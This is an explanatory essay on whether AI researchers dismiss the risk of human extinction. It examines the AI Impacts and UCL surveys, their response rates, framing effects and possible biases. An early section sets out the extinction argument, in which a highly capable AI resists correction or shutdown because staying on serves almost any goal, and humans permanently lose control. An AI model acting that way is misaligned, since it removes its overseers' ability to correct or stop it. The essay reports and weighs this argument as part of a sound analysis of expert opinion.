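# What AI experts think about the risk of human extinction, and whether they dismiss it

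## The claim that experts dismiss AI extinction risk, and how it can be tested

AI extinction risk is the chance that artificial intelligence leads to the death of all humans. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that design still better machines, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the danger at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose title refers to AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Scientists, executives and public intellectuals have disputed the risk ever since, as well as what experts think of it. Doubters often say that people who know the AI industry, and academics who know the science, do not take the argument seriously.

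Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who then led the Allen Institute for AI, made the claim in the headline of a 20 September 2016 article: "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". A writer on AI ethics counted most mainstream AI researchers, and technology leaders such as Mark Zuckerberg, among those who find doomsday concerns unfounded in *The fearless side of the great debate* (August 2017). Some researchers who are worried about the risk describe their colleagues similarly. One of them, after ten years in the field, wrote in *Facing AI extinction* (2023) that AI researchers had been too quick to dismiss outsiders' worries as science fiction, and that many did not know the arguments.

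Katja Grace has led four large surveys of AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts. In October 2025 she wrote in the group's *FAQ* that people have often assumed or stated that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. She added that if this were true, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured. Most people cannot check the technical argument themselves, so they give a lot of weight to reports that experts are not worried.

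Etzioni's evidence came from asking fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 people replied, or 41% of those he asked. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Three quarters therefore expected superintelligence at some point, but his question did not cover whether it would be dangerous. His critics added, in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that he had not addressed the explanation that gave Bostrom's book its influence.

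Other sceptics claim nearly the opposite. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball describes extinction by AI as a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. His view is hard to reconcile with the claim that experts dismiss the risk, unless scientists think very differently from people at AI companies, or the people at those companies do not believe what they say.

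### The extinction argument

The argument for extinction risk begins with the observation that each generation of AI systems has been more intelligent than the last. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reasons that one will eventually exceed human intelligence. Systems that can do AI research can also help build their successors, so the last advances may come quickly, which Good called an intelligence explosion. Developers train modern systems with examples and feedback rather than writing out their goals, and they cannot yet check with confidence that a system has learned the goals they intended. Researchers call work on this problem alignment. Developers can correct or switch off a system that is weaker than they are. A far more capable system could stop them, and would have a reason to, since almost any goal is easier to reach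 for a system that keeps running. Humans would then have lost control permanently, and they could die even if the system had no malice toward them. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) raises the concern that AI could cause human extinction as a side effect, much as humans have driven other species to extinction by outcompeting them for resources.

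Opponents describe the argument in similar terms. Mohamed El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a critical review, summarises it as a chain from intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. The critics disagree about which link is weak. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, disputes the first, arguing that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or even whether they are possible. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated upwards. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

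Another objection is that the argument for extinction risk depends on several assumptions. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on an online forum, lists five: that superintelligence is possible, that it escapes control, that it is centralised, that it acts as an agent, and that it decides to destroy humanity. If each had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 3%. At 90% each, it would be about 59%. People who worry about extinction would drop the last assumption, because AI could destroy humanity as a side effect without deciding to.

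Experts can give a low probability of extinction for different reasons, which complicates any count of how many dismiss the risk. One may think superintelligence is a century away, another may think it is impossible, and a third may expect engineers to solve alignment in time.

### Three readings of the claim

When people say that experts dismiss the risk, they may mean that most experts give extinction a negligible probability. Surveys and forecasting panels can help test this claim because they put the same question to many people. The best-known surveys are evidence against it. In 2023, the median answers to AI Impacts' questions were 5% or 10%, though these were for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", not extinction alone. What counts as negligible is a matter of judgement. Inside an AI company, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for great uncertainty, according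 to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, while hardly anyone outside would board an aircraft or take a medicine at those odds.

They may instead mean that prominent figures dismiss the argument in public. This can be checked against interviews, posts, speeches and signed statements, and one clear example is enough to show that it happens. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, are deeply concerned, so a quotation from one famous scientist is very weak evidence of what the field thinks.

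Dismissing an argument means treating it as not worth answering, which is different from rejecting it with reasons or giving its conclusion a low probability. Pinker stands by the word "preposterous" for most doom scenarios, which sounds like dismissal, but he also gives four arguments against them. A researcher who puts the risk at one in a thousand may still think it is worth spending a career on.

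Both of these assume that experts say in public what they believe in private, which is the hardest part to test. Investigators can compare anonymous surveys with signed statements, collect accounts from former employees, and look up what founders said before they had a company to protect. The journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter asked an employee of a leading AI company whether the founders took the risk seriously. The employee, who had discussed it with them "in very private settings", answered that the concern was usually genuine. This is hearsay from one unnamed person, though one in a position to know. Critics of the extinction scenario can value insider testimony too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) rejects the scenario in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, but he welcomed a researcher's resignation post of September 2026 for what it showed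 about thinking inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

The answers to these questions can differ. Well-known people may dismiss the risk while most of their colleagues, asked anonymously, put it at 5%. If private views differ from public ones, a large collection of quotations is poor evidence about either. Public statements could understate concern if worried employees keep quiet to protect their careers, or overstate it if executives talk up the danger to make their products sound powerful.

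### Who counts as an expert

Surveys most often go to researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences, partly because the conferences list their names, so surveyors don't have to decide who is eminent enough to include. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published in six leading venues. These researchers know how AI systems work, but most have not studied where the systems might lead. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.

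Staff of the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, see systems before release and hear what their colleagues say informally, but their salaries and shares depend on the business. Views also differ between companies, so whether Silicon Valley insiders appear to dismiss the risk depends on which companies are considered. In late 2024 the Obsolete journalist found that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. Among the current heads of the Big Tech firms, only Elon Musk had said so explicitly, and the others generally dismissed the possibility.

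AI safety specialists have usually spent the most time on the argument. But few people spend their careers on a danger they think is imaginary, so a high average estimate in this group partly reflects who joined it. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* draws on Philip Tetlock's forecasting research to raise a more general problem, that experts tend to overestimate the risks that come from their own field. Asking superforecasters, people who made accurate forecasts in past tournaments, partly addresses these problems. They are practised with probabilities, but they earned their records on questions that resolved soon enough to score, and nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction.

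Social scientists and philosophers know about institutions, incentives and how minds work, but may know little about how engineers train a model. Pinker is in this group, so his opinion is relevant to whether intelligence can grow in the way the argument requires, but less relevant to what the next generation of systems will be able to do. Technology critics and their readers are further still from expertise in AI. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the blogger alex wennerberg (2026) says that the audience laughed when he asked about existential risk at a tech critic's book talk. The laugh is evidence of dismissal, but by people who came to hear a critic of the industry.

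### Terms needed to read the evidence

*P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe for humanity. People use it for different outcomes and periods, so the following three estimates can't be meaningfully averaged. Axios gives Hinton's figure as 10% to 20% for extinction. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%.

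Researchers summarise survey answers with a median or a mean. Suppose five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 84%. The *median* is the middle answer, 5%. The *mean* is the sum divided by five, 20%, and it is that high mostly because of one person's answer. Reports of the same survey can therefore sound calm or alarming depending on which figure the writer picked.

*Non-response bias* is error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who declined its survey to give a reason. Twelve did, out of tens of thousands, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI. On the other side, a few people wrote in to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited.

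A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question. Grace discusses an extreme case from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues. Some respondents first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1-in-X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those given under the usual wording. Grace doubts that the lower answers are more reliable and knows of only one such result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suggest the wording of the extinction questions in Grace's own surveys may have been influenced by effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded both AI Impacts and campaigns about AI risk. Grace answers that money for this work has been easy to find, so there is little incentive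 to please a funder.

A *selection effect* occurs when a result reflects who was asked rather than what the wider population thinks. In *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, Alfred MacDonald concludes that "they don't" because eight of the ten AI experts who had answered the question on the website Metafact thought the threat unlikely or extremely unlikely. Lists of worried scientists are also subject to selection effects. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* names eminent researchers who had made strong statements about superintelligence or its risks. The list is enough to refute the claim that no serious AI researcher worries, but nobody can use it to estimate how common those opinions are, because its compiler chose the researchers for their opinions.

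*Preference falsification* is stating in public a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. For example, an engineer who privately puts the chance of extinction at 20% might tell a reporter that the fear is silly because the rest of the team would sneer at any other answer. An employee at a safety-minded company might do the reverse, nodding along in meetings while privately finding the fear silly. When many people hide the same view, the result can be *pluralistic ignorance*, in which many members of a group hold a view and wrongly believe that most others do not. In a university department of ten, for example, seven people might worry about extinction but never mention it, and each might assume from the others' silence that they are not worried. A visitor who relied on overheard conversations would conclude that the department dismisses the risk, but could learn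 from an anonymous questionnaire that most of its members are worried.

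## Surveys that ask AI researchers for a probability of extinction

AI Impacts ran anonymous surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 answers would be the most useful, but AI Impacts does not seem to have published them. Grace's FAQ still listed them as "coming soon" in October 2025. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared the answers of 241 language models with those human researchers gave in 2023, which suggests that no newer human answers were available.

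The most quoted figures therefore date from October 2023, when respondents had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 but none of the models released in 2025 and 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes one of the newer surveys of researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. But people can hold that view about policy while giving very different probabilities of extinction.

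### How AI Impacts ran the surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* is the main account of the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace, Stewart and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2024, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published it in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences. In 2022 it invited a random half of the previous year's authors, because another team was surveying the other half, and 738 people, or 17% of those contacted, answered.

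In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, and tried to reach every author. It collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. Of the people at those working addresses, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. Researchers from the four new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two.

Researchers who worry about AI catastrophe, or who are tired of hearing about it, might decide whether to answer a survey for that reason. To make this less likely, AI Impacts described the topic in its invitation as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. But the email also linked to earlier surveys and named some of the team and their institutions, so a curious recipient could have worked out that the survey would ask about risk.

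The team offered payment for the same purpose, because money attracts people who have no particular interest in the subject. As a test, it first offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to a random 5% of the addresses and asked another 5% to answer for free. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, and the team sent at least four reminders to people who had not answered.

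The full set of questions would have taken far longer than that, so the survey software gave each person a random selection. Each respondent estimated dates for only four of 39 tasks, which ranged from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Most questions therefore have far fewer than 2,778 answers, even though, according to AI Impacts, those who saw an ordinary question answered it 96% of the time on average. The team also tested the wording of questions by randomly assigning respondents to different versions, so a large difference between the groups' answers must come from the wording.

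### The questions and the answers

Every respondent got one general question about the long run, which assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point. The term means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

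Near the end, each respondent also saw one of three more direct questions. About half gave their probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment ...". A quarter saw a loss-of-control version, which replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The remaining quarter saw the first question with the time limit "within the next 100 years".

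| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The same set of answers can have a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. The fifth and sixth answers are both 5, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 163, so the mean is 16.3%, and the last two people contribute 120 of the 163. If the most worried person had said 7% instead of 70%, the mean would have dropped to 10% and the median would have stayed at 5%. A journalist could truthfully report that the typical researcher sees a 5% risk, that the average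 estimate is 16%, that four in ten put the risk at 10% or more, or that four in ten put it at 2% or less.

The real answers were spread out in much the same way, so a single number for what "AI researchers think" leaves out most of the disagreement. On the version with 1,321 answers, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. On the general question, one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 25%.

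On the general question, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. For example, a researcher could put 65% on the two good outcomes, 25% on a neutral one, 5% on a bad one and 5% on an extremely bad one. If a reporter asked whether AI will be good for humanity, this researcher would say yes, and might seem to dismiss the danger.

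The medians have barely changed between surveys. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The two direct questions that AI Impacts asked in both 2022 and 2023 had medians of 5% and 10% each time, although only 149 and 162 people answered them in 2022. But the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

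Over the same fourteen months or so, the respondents' forecast of when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible moved from 2060 to 2047, yet if anything they became slightly less pessimistic about it. The progress of 2025 and 2026, years missing from the surveys, may have raised researchers' estimates of the risk, but that isn't a safe assumption, because their estimates didn't rise the last time they came to expect powerful AI much sooner.

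The team also asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 11% answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent", so a majority thought that misunderstandings explained much of the concern. The question did not mention extinction, and Grace and colleagues suggest that the answers may reflect a belief that the general public misunderstands AI. Still, someone who talks to AI researchers could easily come away thinking that they dismiss the whole subject.

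Many respondents took the underlying argument seriously. The team showed some of them a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's concern that an advanced AI system may follow its instructions to the letter and still bring about something nobody wanted. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. They did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. The team defined this research broadly as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI.

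Respondents were more concerned about more familiar dangers. When they rated eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Fewer said the same about a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals are wrong.

### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the survey, and critics have accused it of a doom-laden framing. Their concern is reasonable, because repeated questions about catastrophe may lead people to treat it as a real possibility. People who have to give a probability for something will also often give one above zero, even if they had never considered it before.

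Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that critics misunderstand what the survey contains. Half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before seeing extinction mentioned, even as an example, and the direct question about extinction came at the end. The general question also presents human flourishing on equal terms with extinction, and its median was 5% too, which a slanted direct question can't explain.

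The framing did affect the mean, which was 16.2% on the direct question and 9% on the general one. Respondents to the general question had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, while respondents to the direct question could allow that it might never arrive. If anything, that assumption should have made the general question's mean higher. It was probably lower because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which discouraged very large numbers. The 16% figure therefore partly reflects the format of one question as well as the views of the field.

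The loss-of-control version covers only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so its probability cannot be higher than that of all the ways put together. But people who saw this version gave higher answers, with a median of 10% instead of 5% and a mean about three points higher. Chance alone would produce such a gap in the means less than one time in a hundred. Psychologists have found that people often judge a specific story to be more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, and naming a cause seems to have had that effect here. Wording can evidently double the median, but none of the wordings that AI Impacts tried brought it close to zero.

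The effects are even larger for questions about dates. Respondents forecast a 50% chance that machines could do all *tasks* better than humans by 2047, but the same chance for all *occupations* only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues accept that such gaps count against the accuracy of the forecasts, and add that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. This would be a serious weakness in an estimate of how dangerous AI is. It matters less for finding out whether researchers dismiss the danger, since a poor forecaster can still sincerely believe that there is a 5% chance of disaster.

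When Baobao Zhang and colleagues put the question about long-run outcomes to NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019, the median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 2%, lower than the 5% above. They contacted 2,652 people, and 524 (20%) took part. It is unclear whether the difference comes from the year, the respondents or the rest of the questionnaire, but a fair range for this question should include both figures.

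#### Funding

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the project. Both support work on reducing AI risk, so critics ask whether AI Impacts had an incentive to find that researchers are worried. Grace says that money for such surveys has been easy to find, and points out that much of the money raised for this one went to the respondents. She argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias to please the funders.

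The survey's design is a better safeguard than this argument about motives. AI Impacts has kept the questions almost the same since 2016, so nobody could have adjusted them to suit a later funder. The team registered its 2023 analysis plan in advance and posted the anonymised answers online, so anyone can recalculate every figure. The people who chose the original questions may still have been worried about extinction already, which could have influenced the framing. The comparisons between question versions are the best evidence on whether framing affected the answers.

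#### Small probabilities

Respondents may write 5% when they mean "very unlikely". The main evidence is Karger and colleagues' "1-in-X" experiment, part of a project built around a forecasting tournament. The experiment lowered estimates nearly a million-fold. If AI researchers' estimates fell by the same factor, their 5% would become roughly 1 in 20 million. Someone who puts the risk that low has, for practical purposes, dismissed it.

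Grace gives several reasons to doubt that the result carries over. A researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many respondents also gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and it is hard to believe that they all meant a minuscule number. She suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting those would not change the median.

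She also notes that people who have thought a lot about the subject have probably come across other rare risks. If such examples sharply reduced people's estimates, this group should give lower answers, but its median was 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little. However, people who are already worried are more likely to think a lot about the subject, which weakens the comparison.

The participants in Karger's experiment were college graduates, and AI researchers tend to have more practice with numbers. The experiment also changed two things at once, the examples of rare events and the answer format, so the result does not show which of them mattered. Being told that lightning kills one person in 300,000 may pull answers down just as a percentage scale pulls them up, in which case neither number is the person's "real" belief. The best check is to look at questions that don't ask for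 a number, because the choice between "5%" and "1 in X" can't affect the answers. On one such question, 54% of respondents called Russell's problem at least very important, which is hard to reconcile with a private belief that the danger is only one in twenty million.

#### Extinction and disempowerment

Each direct question AI Impacts put to researchers combined extinction with disempowerment, and its general question used extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. A researcher who expects humans to survive under permanent machine rule could therefore have answered 50% while giving extinction almost no chance. According to Scientific American, the headlines of January 2024 were all versions of the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, a probability AI Impacts never asked for.

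Grace lists combining the two outcomes among the survey's real weaknesses. She did it to cover every scenario that would in effect end humanity, whether or not everyone dies. As a result, nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, though she sees some evidence that the share is low. Several respondents wrote in about other risks, and in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about those than about extinction.

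The objection is correct, and the headlines were wrong. Someone who gives a 5% chance to extinction or disempowerment could give extinction alone anything from 0% to 5%, so the survey sets only an upper limit. But the objection gives less support to the claim that researchers dismiss the argument for extinction. Most of the steps in that argument concern how humans could permanently lose control to AI, and extinction is one possible result. Someone who gives permanent disempowerment a 5% chance may doubt that it would lead to extinction, but has not dismissed the earlier steps.

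### The 85% who did not answer

The most important objection is that most of the invited researchers never replied. For example, if AI Impacts invites 100 researchers and 15 answer, a median answer of 5% means that at least 8 of them gave 5% or more. Among all 100, the number who would give 5% or more could be as few as 8 if none of the other 85 would, or at least 93 if all of them would.

The two limits are 85 points apart because 85% of the researchers invited did not answer. Inviting more people would not have narrowed the gap at the same response rate, so the survey's size, which its defenders often mention, does not help here. The actual share of respondents who gave at least 5% on the general question was 58%, and using that figure only shifts the limits to about 9% and 94%. We can therefore use the survey to draw conclusions about researchers in general only if we have other evidence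 about who responds.

That evidence matters because who takes part can greatly change a survey's result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard University whose audience answered nearly the same question as the 1,321 researchers. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%. The people who ran the study attribute the gap partly to self-selection. However, the audience also differed from AI researchers in other ways, chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years later.

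AI Impacts defends its response rate as normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but based on that analysis, the team expected only about 10% for a survey mailed to more than 20,000 people. A University College London survey that recruited AI researchers in a similar way got 4%. These comparisons show that the team did a competent job, but not that the answers are representative, since a survey with a typical response rate can still be biased.

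#### Did worried researchers answer more often?

People who work on AI safety were probably somewhat more likely to respond to the survey, because they often know about it and like to take part. But there cannot have been many of them, since nearly all would presumably have been among the 10.3% of respondents with a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

The best evidence comes from the respondents who had thought least about the subject, because they had little reason to join a survey to promote a cause. AI Impacts looked separately at those who had given it "very little" thought (the survey's explanation was that they couldn't remember any) or "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times). Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group.

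The fame of the organization running the survey does not seem to have mattered much either. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos and institutions, some associated with AI safety and some not, and saw no systematic effect on the response rate. She was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time, so this was not a careful experiment. The 2016 survey is perhaps more convincing, because hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts then, yet the response rate was somewhat higher and the median probability of extremely bad outcomes was already 5%.

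#### Did dismissive researchers stay away?

It is harder to rule out that the survey misses researchers who have thought about extinction, decided the risk is nonsense, and ignore any email from people who study it. They differ from respondents who have barely thought about extinction. Dietterich's refusal shows that objections to the survey can keep an eminent researcher out of it.

Grace replies that if many researchers disliked the subject enough to refuse the survey, some of those who didn't see it coming should have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Few did, and 95% of the people who answered anything got to the end. She calculates that the median answer would still be 5% even if the people who quit or skipped the direct question were exactly the least worried ones. Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing, but they could see only the first three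 pages, and extinction came up only on the third.

This is good evidence that few people quit the survey in disgust, but weaker evidence about those who never opened it. By the time respondents reached the direct question, they had spent most of the 16 minutes and were expecting $50, so an irritated researcher had good reason to finish. Based on a small informal poll, Grace put the share of non-respondents who might have stayed away because of their opinions at roughly 10%, although she thinks that is too high. Suppose that 10% is right, that all of these people would have answered below 5%, and that everyone else would have answered as the respondents did. The share of invited researchers giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome would then be 53% instead of 58%.

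#### Were the respondents typical in other ways?

Grace and colleagues also checked whether respondents resembled non-respondents by looking up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. They found that researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invited researcher. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for researchers with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia.

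These gaps mostly do not seem to have raised the estimates. Respondents from industry and from academia had the same median, 5%. Those who took their first degree in Asia had a median of 10%, so a survey with more of them might have produced a higher figure. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of each sample.

Seniority had a small effect. Among respondents with more than 1,000 citations, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, almost the same share as among all respondents. Those with twenty or more years in their field were somewhat less worried, but 48% of them still gave at least a 5% chance, which few people would call negligible.

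Surveys could also be biased in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. They might expect powerful AI sooner than their colleagues do, or expect it to turn out better, and these two kinds of optimism would affect estimates of extinction risk differently.

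Grace and colleagues call the similarity of the answers across questions, years and groups robust evidence that most AI researchers saw a nontrivial risk. The claim that "most" did is less secure, because it depends on the views of people who didn't respond. Among respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, the share among everyone invited would be below half. A nine-point difference between people who answer surveys and people who don't would not be surprising.

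For AI researchers as a group to dismiss the risk, non-respondents would have to differ far more from respondents. If non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give a probability of 5% or more, about a third of all those invited would still do so. If they were a quarter as likely, about a fifth would. The share would come close to the lower limit of 9% only if almost every non-respondent gave a probability below 5%, which fewer than half of respondents did. The checks on interest, drop-outs and demographics show no sign of a difference that large.

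Grace suggests offering some researchers much more than $50 to respond. The larger payment should bring in people who would otherwise have ignored the survey, and their answers would give some idea of what the remaining non-respondents think.

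## Surveys that ask AI researchers what worries them and what should be done

A team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) present this as a corrective to the attention that long-term, speculative dangers receive. They published their full analysis in March 2026 but collected the answers in June and July 2024, about nine months after AI Impacts ran its 2023 survey.

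The two surveys seem to contradict each other. The median researcher in one gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a 5% chance, while hardly anyone in the other mentioned it. The UCL team sees this as a reason to distrust probability questions, but it may equally be a reason to distrust the 3% figure as a measure of what researchers believe.

### How the UCL team ran its survey

Nobody keeps a list of the world's AI researchers, so the team built one from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before or instead of publishing them in a journal. The team collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four subject areas: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing. These papers had 165,226 authors. The team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, sent two reminders and offered no payment.

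AI Impacts had invited only people who published in six leading venues. The UCL list was broader, and included scientists from other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI. Three quarters of the UCL respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and another fifth said it involved AI somewhat. The survey was only in English, but respondents worked in 92 countries, and 77% were at universities or research organisations.

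This survey's response rate is given as either 7.6% or about 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey (7,595 of the 99,516 people invited). Of the 5,318 who finished, the team analysed 4,260, or 4.3% of those invited, leaving out anyone who had not ticked "yes" on the consent form. The question about the greatest worry drew 3,718 answers, from 3.7% of those invited.

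The 7.6% is more comparable to AI Impacts' 15%, because both count people who did not finish. By either measure, the UCL team heard from more researchers than AI Impacts did, but from a smaller share of those it invited. O'Donovan and colleagues think theirs is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. As with AI Impacts, a large sample does not correct for who chose to answer, and the team assumes there was some self-selection. People who care about AI's effects on society may have been especially likely to reply, since there was no payment to attract those who care less.

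### What the researchers wrote

Respondents typed their greatest worry in their own words. The team first tried software that sorts text by topic, found it unhelpful, and read the answers instead. One member grouped a tenth of them into 65 categories, which the team then reduced to 51. An answer could go into as many as three. These are the most common categories, along with those closest to the extinction argument and a few that suggest the opposite view:

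| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI (superintelligent or sentient systems) | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| No worry at all | 1.4% |
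| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3.4% for existential risk is about 126 people. The category covers any fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, so some of them may not have been thinking of extinction.

The 3% figure also depends on how finely the team divided the answers, and it is close to the lowest one could take from them. Fear of losing control to AI could fall under existential risk, alignment and control, or disempowerment. Those three categories add up to 8.4%, though anyone whose answer went into two of them counts twice. The overlap is probably small, because when O'Donovan and colleagues combined four categories about how people use AI, which add up to 26.8%, they got nearly 25%. If the overlap is similar here, about 8% of respondents raised the loss of control or an existential catastrophe, more than raised jobs. Other worries would also rise if the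 team merged them with related categories, so this doesn't make loss of control a leading concern.

Some respondents dismissed the danger. One, whose answer the team categorized under malicious use, wrote "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" and blamed the people who deploy much stupider systems. Another complained that people see AI as evil, as if they lived in a science-fiction film. More researchers named hype than existential risk as a concern, though hype includes both overblown promises and overblown fears.

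These attitudes depended heavily on what people expected AI to become. The team asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, but did not define the term, which usually means AI with the full range of human mental abilities. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest did neither. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% and 10%, respectively.

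O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. That is hard to reconcile with half of the researchers calling AGI inevitable. AGI would not have to be superintelligent, but someone who expects machines to match humans at everything has accepted an early step of the extinction argument. But those who called AGI inevitable were more likely than other respondents to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and they saw more benefits than risks overall, according to Tech Brew's (2025) coverage of the first results.

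### The case against asking for a probability

The UCL team left out probabilities partly because asking for one imposes a frame. Respondents asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction have to discuss AI on those terms, even if they think the question is silly or would rather talk about surveillance. The number they enter then becomes a headline about what scientists fear, although they might never have raised the subject themselves.

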